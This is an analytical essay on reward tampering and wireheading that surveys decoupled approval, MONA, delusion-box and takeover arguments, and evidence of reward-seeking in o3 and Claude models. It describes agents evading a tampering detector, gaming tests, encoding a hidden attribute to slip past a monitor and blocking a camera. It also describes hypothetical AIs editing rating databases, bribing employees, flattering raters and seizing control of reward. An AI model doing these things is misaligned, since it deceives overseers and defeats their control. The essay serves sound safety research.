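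Decoupling still weakens the incentive to tamper here. An agent that tampers 1% of the time receives an average bonus of 0.05 for tampering, compared with 5 under ordinary training. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee would still hold if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough at each step. How rare they must be depends on the size of the bonus. Raising the bonus from 5 to 100 lowers the threshold from 20% to 1%.

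They simulated a problem much like the one in the second row, with a bonus of 10 and random starting preferences. Decoupled policy gradients favoured the approved action more than 80% of the time in 95 of 100 runs, and ordinary approval training did so in none. Decoupled Q-learning succeeded in 98 runs with a correction that makes updates smaller for queries the policy was more likely to choose, and in 15 without it.

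The agent draws its action and its query independently, but both come from a policy that changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent often tampers and often asks about tampering. Those queries then often get high ratings, even though asking about tampering never caused a high rating. The source and its feedback function were the same with and without the correction, so we can't tell from the feedback function alone what an algorithm will favour.

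### A better mood or a changed opinion

Whether decoupling protects a human source depends on which row of the table persuasion resembles. Suppose the travel assistant pays a customer a compliment, and the customer feels more generous about everything. The customer would then give a higher rating to offering a morning flight, to offering an evening flight, and to paying another compliment. If all the ratings rise by the same amount, this is the second row and the effect cancels. (Real scales have a top, which weakens the result a little. If ratings can't go above 5, work and tampering both get 5 while the good mood lasts, and work's lead shrinks from 1 to 1 − p.)

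Now suppose the assistant argues that a good trip needs a premium seat, and the customer comes to believe it. Ratings for selling upgrades rise, while ratings for finding a cheaper flight may not. This is closer to the last row of the table, and it is probably worse, because the bonus in the table lasts for one rating, while an opinion can last for years. Once the customer is convinced, every later query about upgrades gets the bonus, whatever the assistant is doing at the time. Decoupling can't undo this, because it separates an action from its own rating but not from the effects of earlier actions on the rater. Selling upgrades wins if the share of ratings the customer gives while convinced is above 0.2, and if the customer is convinced for good, the comparison is back to 5 against 1.

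Most persuasion seems to be of this second kind, since persuading people usually means changing their minds about something in particular. Flattery could be either kind, since it may only cheer a customer up, or it may also teach the customer to expect flattery and mark down an assistant that doesn't offer it.

A program can also be corrupted in both ways. Adding 5 to every number in the ratings file is the first kind, and rewriting the rule that scores upgrades is the second. The practical difference is again that engineers can restore the program from a clean copy. Rohin Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter that the environment in the original experiments reset after each episode, which undid any tampering. He added that in many realistic cases there would be no way to reset the reward.

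### Apples, registers and a locked door

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupling in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. An ordinary simulator sends the reward straight to the learning algorithm, where the agent can't tamper with it. REALab instead stores the feedback in a *register*, a pair of blocks on the floor whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can corrupt the next reading by pushing one block, or that reading and every later one by pushing the other.

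Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to stand for any source of feedback. In their personal-assistant example, a displaced block represents a change in the user's preferences or in what the user reports. The blocks are a crude model of a person because they can shift all later feedback by a constant, as a lasting good mood might, but can't permanently raise the feedback for particular actions only, as a changed opinion does. The tests therefore left out the case that seems hardest for decoupling.

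In the door task, small apples are worth 1 and lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door, which the agent can open by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. These were the main results in 2020:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
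| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

An episode counted as tampering if the register's reading ever differed by more than 10.0 from the value the source had written. The figures are averages over two training runs per method, measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed between runs by less than 3%, except for standard training, where they varied by 20% across three runs. Two runs are not many, but the gap between 18% and 6% is much larger than the 3% variation.

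The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering was presumably accidental, and the decoupled agent tampered no more often. The drop from 78% to 18% is harder to interpret because the approval agent differed from standard training in several ways. It used policy gradients instead of Q-learning, approval instead of ordinary rewards, and a myopic objective. Among the Q-learning agents, tampering fell from 78% to 26% with myopic approval and to 12% with decoupling.

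The myopic agents without decoupling gathered apples as intended until their route brought them next to a register, which they then picked up and carried. They tampered when an opportunity arose but did not seek one out. Uesato and colleagues conclude that myopia alone may be enough to prevent tampering if every such opportunity is far from the route of a good policy.

This condition is much harder to meet when the feedback comes from a person the agent must talk to. Kumar and colleagues observe that tampering is easier to avoid when a supervised task involves inanimate objects than when it requires conversation with the supervisor. For example, a robot stacking boxes may never come near its rater, but a travel assistant does all its work by talking to its rater and could use any message to tamper with the feedback.

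Penalising detected tampering backfired. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and this detector ended 98% of episodes when they tested it on a separate standard agent. But the agent trained against the detector learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

All of this feedback came from a neural network that stood in for a human approver. The network had learned the value of each action from secure rewards, and it rated a queried action by how much better it was than the average of all available actions. The agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate one at a time.

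### Limits of the guarantee

Everything above assumes that the approver's true feedback is accurate. Decoupling makes accurate feedback harder for a person to give, because they must judge an action that the agent didn't take and imagine what would have followed. In his newsletter, Shah nevertheless described the assumption about tampering as "pretty weak". If the agent asks about rewriting the ratings file, the approver only needs to notice that this doesn't help with the task, not recognise it as tampering.

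Decoupling works well for the ratings file but less well for flattery. A customer asked about a compliment in advance might sincerely approve of it. The feedback would then be uncorrupted in the formal sense, and decoupled training would teach the assistant to flatter. An automated approver that approved of the same compliments would have the same effect.

The proofs also cover much less than the experiments. The convergence result for Q-learning applies to a table with a separate entry for every state and action. For policy gradients, Uesato and colleagues prove convergence to the best policy only when average approval has no suboptimal local peaks, which deep networks do not guarantee. They leave open how the agent generalises, so an agent that never tampers under well-designed checks in training might still tamper elsewhere.

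Another difficulty is that the agent learns from an action only after trying it. If one act of tampering does little harm, it's enough that training doesn't reinforce it, but Shah pointed out that if the agent rewrites the source code of its reward function, the damage is done the first time. He thought that if a system reasons about its actions in advance, removing the incentive might stop it from ever tampering.

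### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues took the myopic part of this approach to language models in 2025. MONA, whose test-writing experiment has already come up, is short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step the agent maximises

r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add all the later rewards. MONA leaves them out, so any foresight that training rewards has to come from the overseer. There is no decoupling, and the agent receives feedback on the action it took.

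The MONA paper targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. It uses the path test for causal influence diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state and ratings, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and ratings.

They compared the two methods in three settings, with the same feedback for both in each:

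| Setting | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code (10 runs per method) | Wrote trivial tests, and code that failed better ones | Lower measured reward, better code |
| Summarising a loan application, then deciding on it (5 runs per method) | Hid the applicant's nationality in the summary and used it | Did not use nationality |
| Pushing one box into a hole under a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

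In the first setting, one problem was to write a program that sorts a list. The ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, always with a list that was already sorted, and then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged.

In the loan setting, the agent saw the full application only when it wrote the summary, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality there. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored close to this, and the ordinary agent scored higher. Both kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply.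 It had learned to pass nationality on through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact figures for the camera setting from the original team's released data. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this behaviour, so MONA must do more than keep the agent from discovering the trick.

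### What remains within a single step

MONA does nothing to discourage actions that earn an undeserved rating immediately. A coding agent, for instance, can look at the expected outputs in its tests and write a program that lists them, and a chatbot can tell users what they already believe. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well.

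When a person rates single replies, most of the problem is manipulation within a single step. In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, who worked on MONA, observed that training on human feedback typically optimises for a single response and so "is kind of MONA already". Yet Farquhar and colleagues say that sycophancy occurs in this kind of training. They defend MONA by arguing that manipulation within one step is usually easier to detect and fix, provided that designers keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. This seems plausible for code but less convincing for conversation, where one well-chosen sentence can mislead a customer.

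Myopia also doesn't make the agent prefer good behaviour when the overseer is indifferent. Filan asked why the MONA agent wrote thorough tests, since easy ones could be just as correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably the language model that scored the tests. Its instructions covered only validity and correctness, but it seemed to score comprehensive tests higher. If it had rated both kinds equally, training would not have favoured either, and the result would have depended on what the agent tended to write before training.

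### When approval depends on outcomes

The protection also depends on how the overseer sets r^A. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of a language model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the approval the agent received depended on how that decision turned out. The training was still myopic, but the agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to it.

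Farquhar and colleagues require that approval depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happened after the agent acted. In the safest method they describe, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve of actions that would help. At the other extreme, the overseer carries out the whole plan, observes the final reward and passes it back to the agent, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

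The incentive to manipulate depends on how much the approver's estimate draws on later ratings, not on whether the approver is human. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval from people, hand-written rules, learned models or AI judges, and they used automated approvers in all three of their settings. If a program simulates the outcome and reports the simulated score, its approval depends on later rewards again. The same happens when a person asks only "will I be happy with this later?", because a plan to manipulate that person could get high approval.

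Filan pressed this point with an intentionally unrealistic story in which an AI system makes chemicals, one of which leaves its user slightly woozy and pleased. The user correctly predicts that they will give it a thumbs-up later, so they give it one now. Filan argued that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees the later reward but not the trick behind it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward is safe, and so is one who sees both. Lindner agreed that this could happen and thought it was likely in a prediction market, where some traders might foresee the high reward. He expected it to be uncommon with a human who just thinks a plan through.

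Because MONA relies on the overseer's foresight, an agent trained with it won't learn a brilliant strategy that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on existing systems, but they wanted researchers to study it before much more capable systems made it necessary.

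### Feedback on the process

*Process-based feedback*, which judges how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself, can seem to offer the same protection. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school mathematics problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, 12.4% had at least one wrong step for the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

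Their results also come close to comparing sources of feedback. The 3.8% came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of each step. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained only on an automatic check of final answers gave 3.4%. The ranges of uncertainty overlap almost completely, and both methods started from a model trained on human-written solutions. To the researchers' surprise, the automatically trained reward model had come to agree more with the human judgements of individual steps than with its own training labels. None of this tested manipulation, because a model solving a word problem had no way to influence its graders.

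Rating each step isn't enough to stop an agent that has a way to manipulate. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments also received a rating for every step, but they still learned to hack because training added the later rewards to the earlier ratings. Lindner said that some researchers had once used "process supervision" to mean what MONA does, but that the term now usually means rewarding individual steps and optimising for their sum. A system trained to optimise that sum lacks the protection that comes from myopia.

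### An approver that has to learn

The MONA camera experiments used near-perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task as intended. Real overseers know less than that policy. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval and found that, with a suitable planning horizon, the agent could still do the task without hacking. Heath replaced the calculated approval with one learned from examples. One simple model estimates the chance that an action belongs to intended behaviour, another estimates the chance that it belongs to hacking, and the agent's reward is the first estimate minus the second.

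The best agent trained with learned approval never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% under calculated approval. Heath suspects it had not learned enough. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and most results come from a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything is unlikely to block a camera and push in two boxes, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn where its approver makes mistakes.

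## Wireheading arguments and whether they single out humans

Myopia and decoupling limit what an agent can gain by influencing its feedback. Wireheading arguments are about an agent that has come to value reward itself and will look for any way to get it. If they are right, even the models in the permutation experiments might have an incentive to manipulate the programs that split up their questions. Step by step, the argument is:

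1. Training produces an agent that values reward itself, and not only the things that earned it.
2. The agent understands what produces its reward.
3. It believes it could take control of that process.
4. Control would bring more reward than doing the task.
5. The agent therefore tries to take control.

No step in the argument refers to a person, so in answer to Shah's follow-up question, it seems to apply to human and automated feedback alike. Shah mostly rejected wireheading as a special worry and saw it as an ordinary example of a broader class of failures. Most of the later dispute is about whether training produces an agent that values reward.

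### Rats and the delusion box

In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that electrical stimulation of certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward. Rats that could switch on the current by pressing a lever kept pressing it. Food and sex affect those regions through the senses, whereas the electrode stimulates them directly. The word "wirehead" comes from a 1969 novella by Larry Niven.

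The rats are a weaker precedent for wireheading in AI systems than the shared name suggests. They didn't have to understand what produced their reward, because the experimenters gave them a lever and they learned what it did from the first few presses. If developers keep an AI system away from its reward process during training, it can't learn by trying in this way. It would have to work out in advance that it could control its reward and that doing so was worthwhile.

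Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analysed agents that can do this kind of reasoning perfectly. These are idealised agents, modelled on a theoretical one called AIXI that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, and no real computer could run them. Each agent has a *delusion box*, which sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs whatever program the agent writes for it. If the world sends the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

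o = d(oᵉ)

where d is the agent's program. At first, d leaves every observation unchanged.

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than

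P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

where the second term generously assumes that the agent would earn the maximum in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If it expects 0.5 from honest work, it will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it may not switch until it is about 91% sure. The formula doesn't depend on who or what computes the reward.

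Ring and Orseau found that an agent can have an incentive to manipulate its inputs even if it doesn't want reward. An agent whose goal is to observe a particular result will program the box to show that result. An agent that wants to predict its observations will feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it can learn little about the world from a program it wrote itself. The incentive seems to depend on whether false inputs can satisfy the agent's aim.

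Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because the box already guarantees its reward and the only remaining threat is a change to the agent itself. This is one reason people worry that a wireheading system would not stay passive once it had secured its reward. Ring and Orseau offer most of these results as informal arguments instead of theorems, and they assume the disputed premise by defining the agent's utility as its reward.

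### The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) tried to argue for more of this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen and Hutter explained their main example plainly in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

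The agent's past rewards could have been either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two have always matched, so the agent has to make them differ to tell which one is the reward. It can do this by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the box, so from then on it tries to maximise the number the camera sees.

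Whether the test is worth running depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, and the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can get 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per step, which makes up for the lost 0.6 after 15 steps. An agent will therefore run the test if it plans over thousands of steps, but not if it is myopic.

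The 2022 paper rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and probably acts rationally on that understanding. An agent that stays close to imitating people might not.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis. An agent that has only ever seen chess positions might have one, because a world that contains nothing but a chessboard is much simpler to describe than a world with a computer that runs chess games.
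4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little. This fails for a sufficiently myopic agent, and the test is impossible for an agent that has stopped learning.
5. If we can't find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably do it. Physically sealing off the agent and its operator might provide such an argument.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

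The assumptions about what is possible and who would win support the paper's larger conclusion that such an agent would threaten human survival. More energy could always make the camera a little safer from asteroids or meddling humans, so the agent would compete with people for all available energy.

The source in this example is a box, but replacing it with a person who holds up a card changes very little, because the sheet of paper works just as well. A person does add some hypotheses, since the reward might depend on what the person thinks, what they write on the card or what the camera sees. But a scoring program also has several stages, and an agent could be uncertain whether its reward depends on the score the program calculates or the score the agent receives.

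### The weakest link

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe how a capable agent might overwrite its reward in a computer's memory before the training algorithm reads it. The reward is stored there whether a person or a program supplies it.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra lists other weak points in the reward process. In her scenario, a fictional company called Magma trains a model called Alex using human feedback and automated rewards. Alex might edit the record of its actions before the raters see it, or change the rating website so that a thumbs-down is stored as a thumbs-up. It might send the raters a fake instruction to press "thumbs up" as an attention check, or bribe a Magma employee with ideas that would get them promoted. Humans do the rating in these examples,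 but some of the attacks are on software, and the bribe would work equally well on an engineer who maintains a scoring program.

An agent that values reward itself has a reason to use whichever of these routes is easiest. Suppose honest work would earn the travel assistant 60 points over the rest of its time in use, full control would earn it 100, and a failed attempt would earn it nothing because the company would shut it down. A route to control is then worth trying if its chance of success is above 60%. Suppose also that flattering customers works 90% of the time and editing the ratings database works 70% of the time. The assistant flatters customers while they are the raters, and edits the database if a scoring program replaces them. If engineers then secure the database, honest work becomes its best option, but it would still prefer the 100 points and would take any new route with more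 than a 60% chance of success.

In this example, replacing the source of feedback changes the assistant's methods but not its motive. In practice, people may still be the easiest source to manipulate. Cotra considers hacking and bribery more speculative than exploiting raters' biases. People would see a hacked website as a frightening violation, and if they discovered one, they could impose a large penalty or begin a major retraining project. They may not recognise subtler manipulation as bad even when they see it.

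### Does training make an agent value reward?

Three assistants could earn identical ratings throughout training and want quite different things. Two situations that never came up in training would separate them:

| What the assistant wants | The rater can't see that a booking failed | The ratings database is open to editing |
|---|---|---|
| Good trips for customers | Admits the failure | Leaves the database alone |
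| A pleased rater | Hides the failure | Leaves the database alone |
| A high number | Hides the failure | Edits the database |

Only the assistant that wants a high number is a wireheader in the full sense. Even that goal is ambiguous, because a company may keep one copy of the reward in a log and use another for training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an agent that wants the number in the log to be high. If the agent changes only the log, the reward used in training stays the same, so training does not favour that behaviour.

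In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner rejected the premise that agents come to value reward. He argued that in policy-gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to an action, and doesn't by itself give the agent a goal. In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is probably processing information about trash then, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. When the robot later learns what the button does, it has no history of acting to get the button pressed. It may even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and put away less trash.

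Some people reply that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want high reward. Turner thinks the same argument would equally predict agents that want other things. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, but most people don't have that as their main aim.

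Cohen answers that an agent can't do some tasks well without paying attention to reward. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games with 50 attempts at each, an agent must use its early scores to find out what earns points and then pursue those things. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to try it elsewhere too. This is a good argument that capable agents will know how to pursue reward, but a weaker one that they will want to when they already have other goals. A monk may correctly predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation, yet refuse it because he doesn't want to become someone who cares about the drug.

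### How strong the pressure is

Another reply to Cotra concerns agents that understand their reward perfectly well. If an agent already does what its raters want, training has little left to gain by making it care about the ratings. The step formula for the lying travel assistant makes this more exact. Let p now be the probability that the assistant acts from a desire for reward instead of a desire to help. The expected push towards the desire for reward is proportional to

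p(1 − p) · (average reward when seeking reward − average reward when helping).

If the two motives lead to different behaviour in one conversation in a thousand, and seeking reward earns 0.6 more in that conversation, the difference in the brackets is only 0.0006.

Cotra thinks the difference is much larger when people give feedback on a wide range of tasks. In almost every complex episode, an agent could do slightly better by thinking about its reward and being slightly dishonest, for example by hiding a small flaw or telling raters what they like to hear. If this adds just 0.02 to every rating, the pressure to do it is more than 30 times as strong as in the previous case. A critic found this mostly convincing but asked whether the agent would need to reason about reward to find these gains. It might learn each trick as a separate habit, or care about reward only as one motive among several.

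The source of feedback affects the strength of this incentive through the signals it gives. An agent has nothing to gain by thinking about a program that accepts only valid mathematical proofs, but quite a lot to gain by thinking about a rater with predictable political biases or a test suite with gaps.

Cotra doubts that using many different raters would cancel out their biases, because the agent could learn to guess from small cues what sort of person is rating it. She adds that more varied tasks make it more useful for the agent to ask how to get reward in each particular episode. Turner's essay similarly allows that many different tasks could all strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens its own habits only occasionally. If so, a mixture of human and automated sources of feedback may favour a general desire for reward more than either kind alone, because reward is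 what they have in common.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the desire could also appear later, without any successful tampering in training. They compare an AI system to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. The grown bear realises that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand, and loses interest in the tricks. Similarly, an AI system that comes to understand computers and machine learning might look back at its training and notice that each success ended with a high value in a certain memory location. It could reinterpret everything it had learned as ways of getting that value. Bengio and colleagues call this the uniquely correct way to generalise, since it explains every past reward and would give the maximum reward at every future step.

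The bear analogy doesn't establish that training makes a neural network want reward. The bear wanted fish before anyone trained it, and the trainer used that desire, but a network has no prior desire for a number in memory. Bengio and colleagues write that a "reward-motivated" agent would be justified in tampering, which is plausible, but a system that cares about good trips can understand its training equally well and still care about them. They do show that careful supervision isn't enough to rule out the danger. An agent that values reward can plan to tamper without ever having tried it, and it has a reason to hide the plan until it can succeed.

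### What language models know before their first rating

Turner's robot learned to deal with trash before it had any concept of reward, so that concept came too late to shape its main goals. A language model has read about rewards, raters and reward-seeking AI systems before anyone rates it, so thoughts about getting a high reward can be present from the start, and training can then strengthen them. Models might also pick up the idea that smart AI systems always chase reward, and act accordingly. By 2025, Turner had accepted that he missed the importance of this earlier reading in 2022. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he used to, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

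This knowledge could make the source matter even when the signals are equal. Suppose two copies of a model give the same replies and receive the same ratings, but one believes the ratings come from a person and the other believes they come from automated tests. If training strengthens whatever led to each reply, the first copy might come to care about pleasing people and the second about passing tests. This is compatible with the argument from identical training data, since the copies' beliefs already differ. These motives would lead to different behaviour. For example, the first copy might flatter a stranger who has no influence on its reward, while the second might search its computer for test files.

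A model that wanted only to maximize its reward would treat people and tests alike, as means to that reward. Knowing who or what gives the feedback therefore seems to matter most for motives that fall short of wireheading, such as wanting to please a particular kind of grader.

### Evidence of reward-seeking in trained models

The experiment in which a version of o3 broke its promises was part of a larger attempt by Højmark and colleagues to measure *reward-seeking*. They define this as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. For most of their tests they used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. They again trained two copies of a model on invented documents that set the grader's preference against another party's, with the preferences reversed for the second copy. Their basic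 measure is

how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it − how often it does so when the other party prefers it.

The other party is needed because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. It could then be following the grader's taste to try to help users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known loyalties. A model they had trained to please graders favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points on short programming tasks. The method worked less well for a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think this model had learned its loyalty weakly and already favoured the grader before that training.

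They then compared four versions of o3 from successive stages of the same training run. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's average influence grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap changed much less. Training a model to cheat had a similar effect to the later stages of o3's training. On the choice between two ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the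 work, this matches Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

The grader in these documents was an automated process, and the models followed its preferences over those of human users. This suggests that a grader's influence comes from its control over reward and doesn't depend on its being human. But none of the documents described a human grader with the same preferences, so the study can't show whether a model would follow a human grader more or less closely than an automated one.

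The study doesn't distinguish an agent that wants to please the grader from one that wants a high score, because using the grader's favourite quotation marks achieves both. The definition also covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding further training. Turner has proposed a stricter test. He would accept that a system pursues reward itself if ordinary training made it choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward in more than 70% of varied cases, and if it also tried to influence the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues' results don't meet that standard, but they count against the idea that these models cared only about what users or developers wanted.

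Højmark and colleagues report two findings by Anthropic about the internal activity of its Claude models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading this activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was apparently helping it get reward.

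Models' written reasoning is harder to interpret. In one test, a late version of o3 considered what would "maximize final reward". Elsewhere, a user asked it for an odd number, but it gave more weight to a stray line of text about a grader that preferred even ones. According to OpenAI, such versions also developed their own words for whatever was judging them, including "watchers" and "scoreboard". This kind of reasoning became more common even though successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training tasks OpenAI examined, so a model doesn't seem to need much practice at cheating to start thinking about its grader. But a model that writes "reward" may just mean doing well, may be repeating how people write about AI, or may want approval for some further purpose.

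Comparing o3 before and after safety training doesn't answer the question either. In a test where the model could falsify records, the share of runs with reasoning about oversight or feedback fell from 54.9% before safety training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had acquired better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing its reasoning down. In another test, where a high score would prevent the model's release, the share of runs with such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

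*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on LessWrong, doubts that models pursue approval as a goal. It argues that Claude Opus doesn't behave like a system trying to satisfy its user, or even to fool a dim judge into thinking the user is satisfied, because it is nearly impossible to get the model to act on what such a goal would imply. It instead describes Opus as obeying an overpowering urge. One of the researchers behind the contrastive experiments cited them in reply. The experiments are a reasonable answer for o3, since a fixed habit should not reverse when a model's beliefs about its grader reverse, but they didn't test Opus.

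Both descriptions may be partly right. In May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* described the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a desire to perform well in training and evaluations. A model with such a desire may not value the reward number in memory, but it could still mislead either a person or a program to get a good result.

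## How much an agent learns about a human who grades it

An agent that wants a good result from its grader needs to know something about how the grader works. If the grader is a person, the agent might learn this from the grading itself. A human grader could then be more dangerous than a program, even if the incentive to manipulate were the same, because the agent would learn more of what it needs to manipulate people. This can't happen if the human and the program give strictly identical signals. But they usually give feedback on different things, and much of the debate between Garrabrant and Shah was about what an agent would learn from that feedback.

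### Prediction and manipulation

An agent has an incentive to *predict* its feedback source if knowing what signal the source would return helps the agent earn more reward. This is separate from an incentive to manipulate the source. For example, a travel assistant that works out that a customer dreads early flights can serve the customer well by booking a later one. It can also manipulate the customer by using what it knows to make a 6 a.m. flight sound like a bargain.

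The incentive to understand people and the incentive to influence them can each exist without the other. A model that has to guess how last year's juries voted gains from understanding jurors but cannot influence them. An agent can also discover by trial and error that hiding failures earns approval, without any model of what its rater believes.

In iterated amplification, the model is trained only to predict what a human with helpers would answer. In the comment thread where Shah asked his question, Garrabrant said he could imagine arguing that amplification, done right, gives no incentive to manipulate the human. (How training acts on the later rounds complicates this.) But he thought it at least rewards predicting the human over a wide range of inputs, which he considered very similar to manipulating them. If an agent has learned a function f(m) that gives a person's likely response to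 any message m, then to manipulate that person it needs only to search for the message with the highest f(m). The wide range matters because a predictor that has seen only responses to honest messages may be quite wrong about how the same person responds to flattery.

This is also why Garrabrant didn't worry about the permutation puzzles. A person who strictly follows a written procedure for splitting them up reveals almost nothing about how people think. He said Shah could change his mind about richer tasks by convincing him either that the training gives no incentive to predict people in general, or that this incentive is "sufficiently far" from an incentive to manipulate them.

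Shah claimed neither outright. He granted that many of the skills overlap, in both directions, and said he didn't know what else "sufficiently far" might mean. But overlapping skills don't make two behaviours the same. Medical schools teach most of what a poisoner needs to know, but we don't usually conclude that they give their students an incentive to poison people. Shah also thought that no approach could make thinking about humans completely useless to an AI system, since the system can learn something even from the fact that humans decided to build it. He preferred to ask how much a given setup encourages thinking about humans.

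### Transistors and marketing

Garrabrant and Shah continued their discussion live on 28 February 2021, with Eli Tyre of the Center for Applied Rationality facilitating. Bensinger (2021) published the edited transcript that August as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*.

Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans. His main claim was that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what people want it to do, not on the source of its feedback. In the earlier thread he had put sales and marketing at one end and the automated puzzles at the other. A system that learns to design better transistors would be near the puzzles even with a human in the loop, because it would mostly learn about transistors, or perhaps about how people think about transistors. The claim is plausible at the marketing end too, since a marketing system trained only on an automated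 count of sales will still learn what makes people buy.

Garrabrant replied that amplification requires more of people than the task does, because they also oversee the work, whatever the task is. If people had a knack for solving differential equations that they couldn't write down as code, a system could copy the knack and learn little else about them. But Garrabrant thought the oversight would bring in "the richness of being human" even if the task avoided it.

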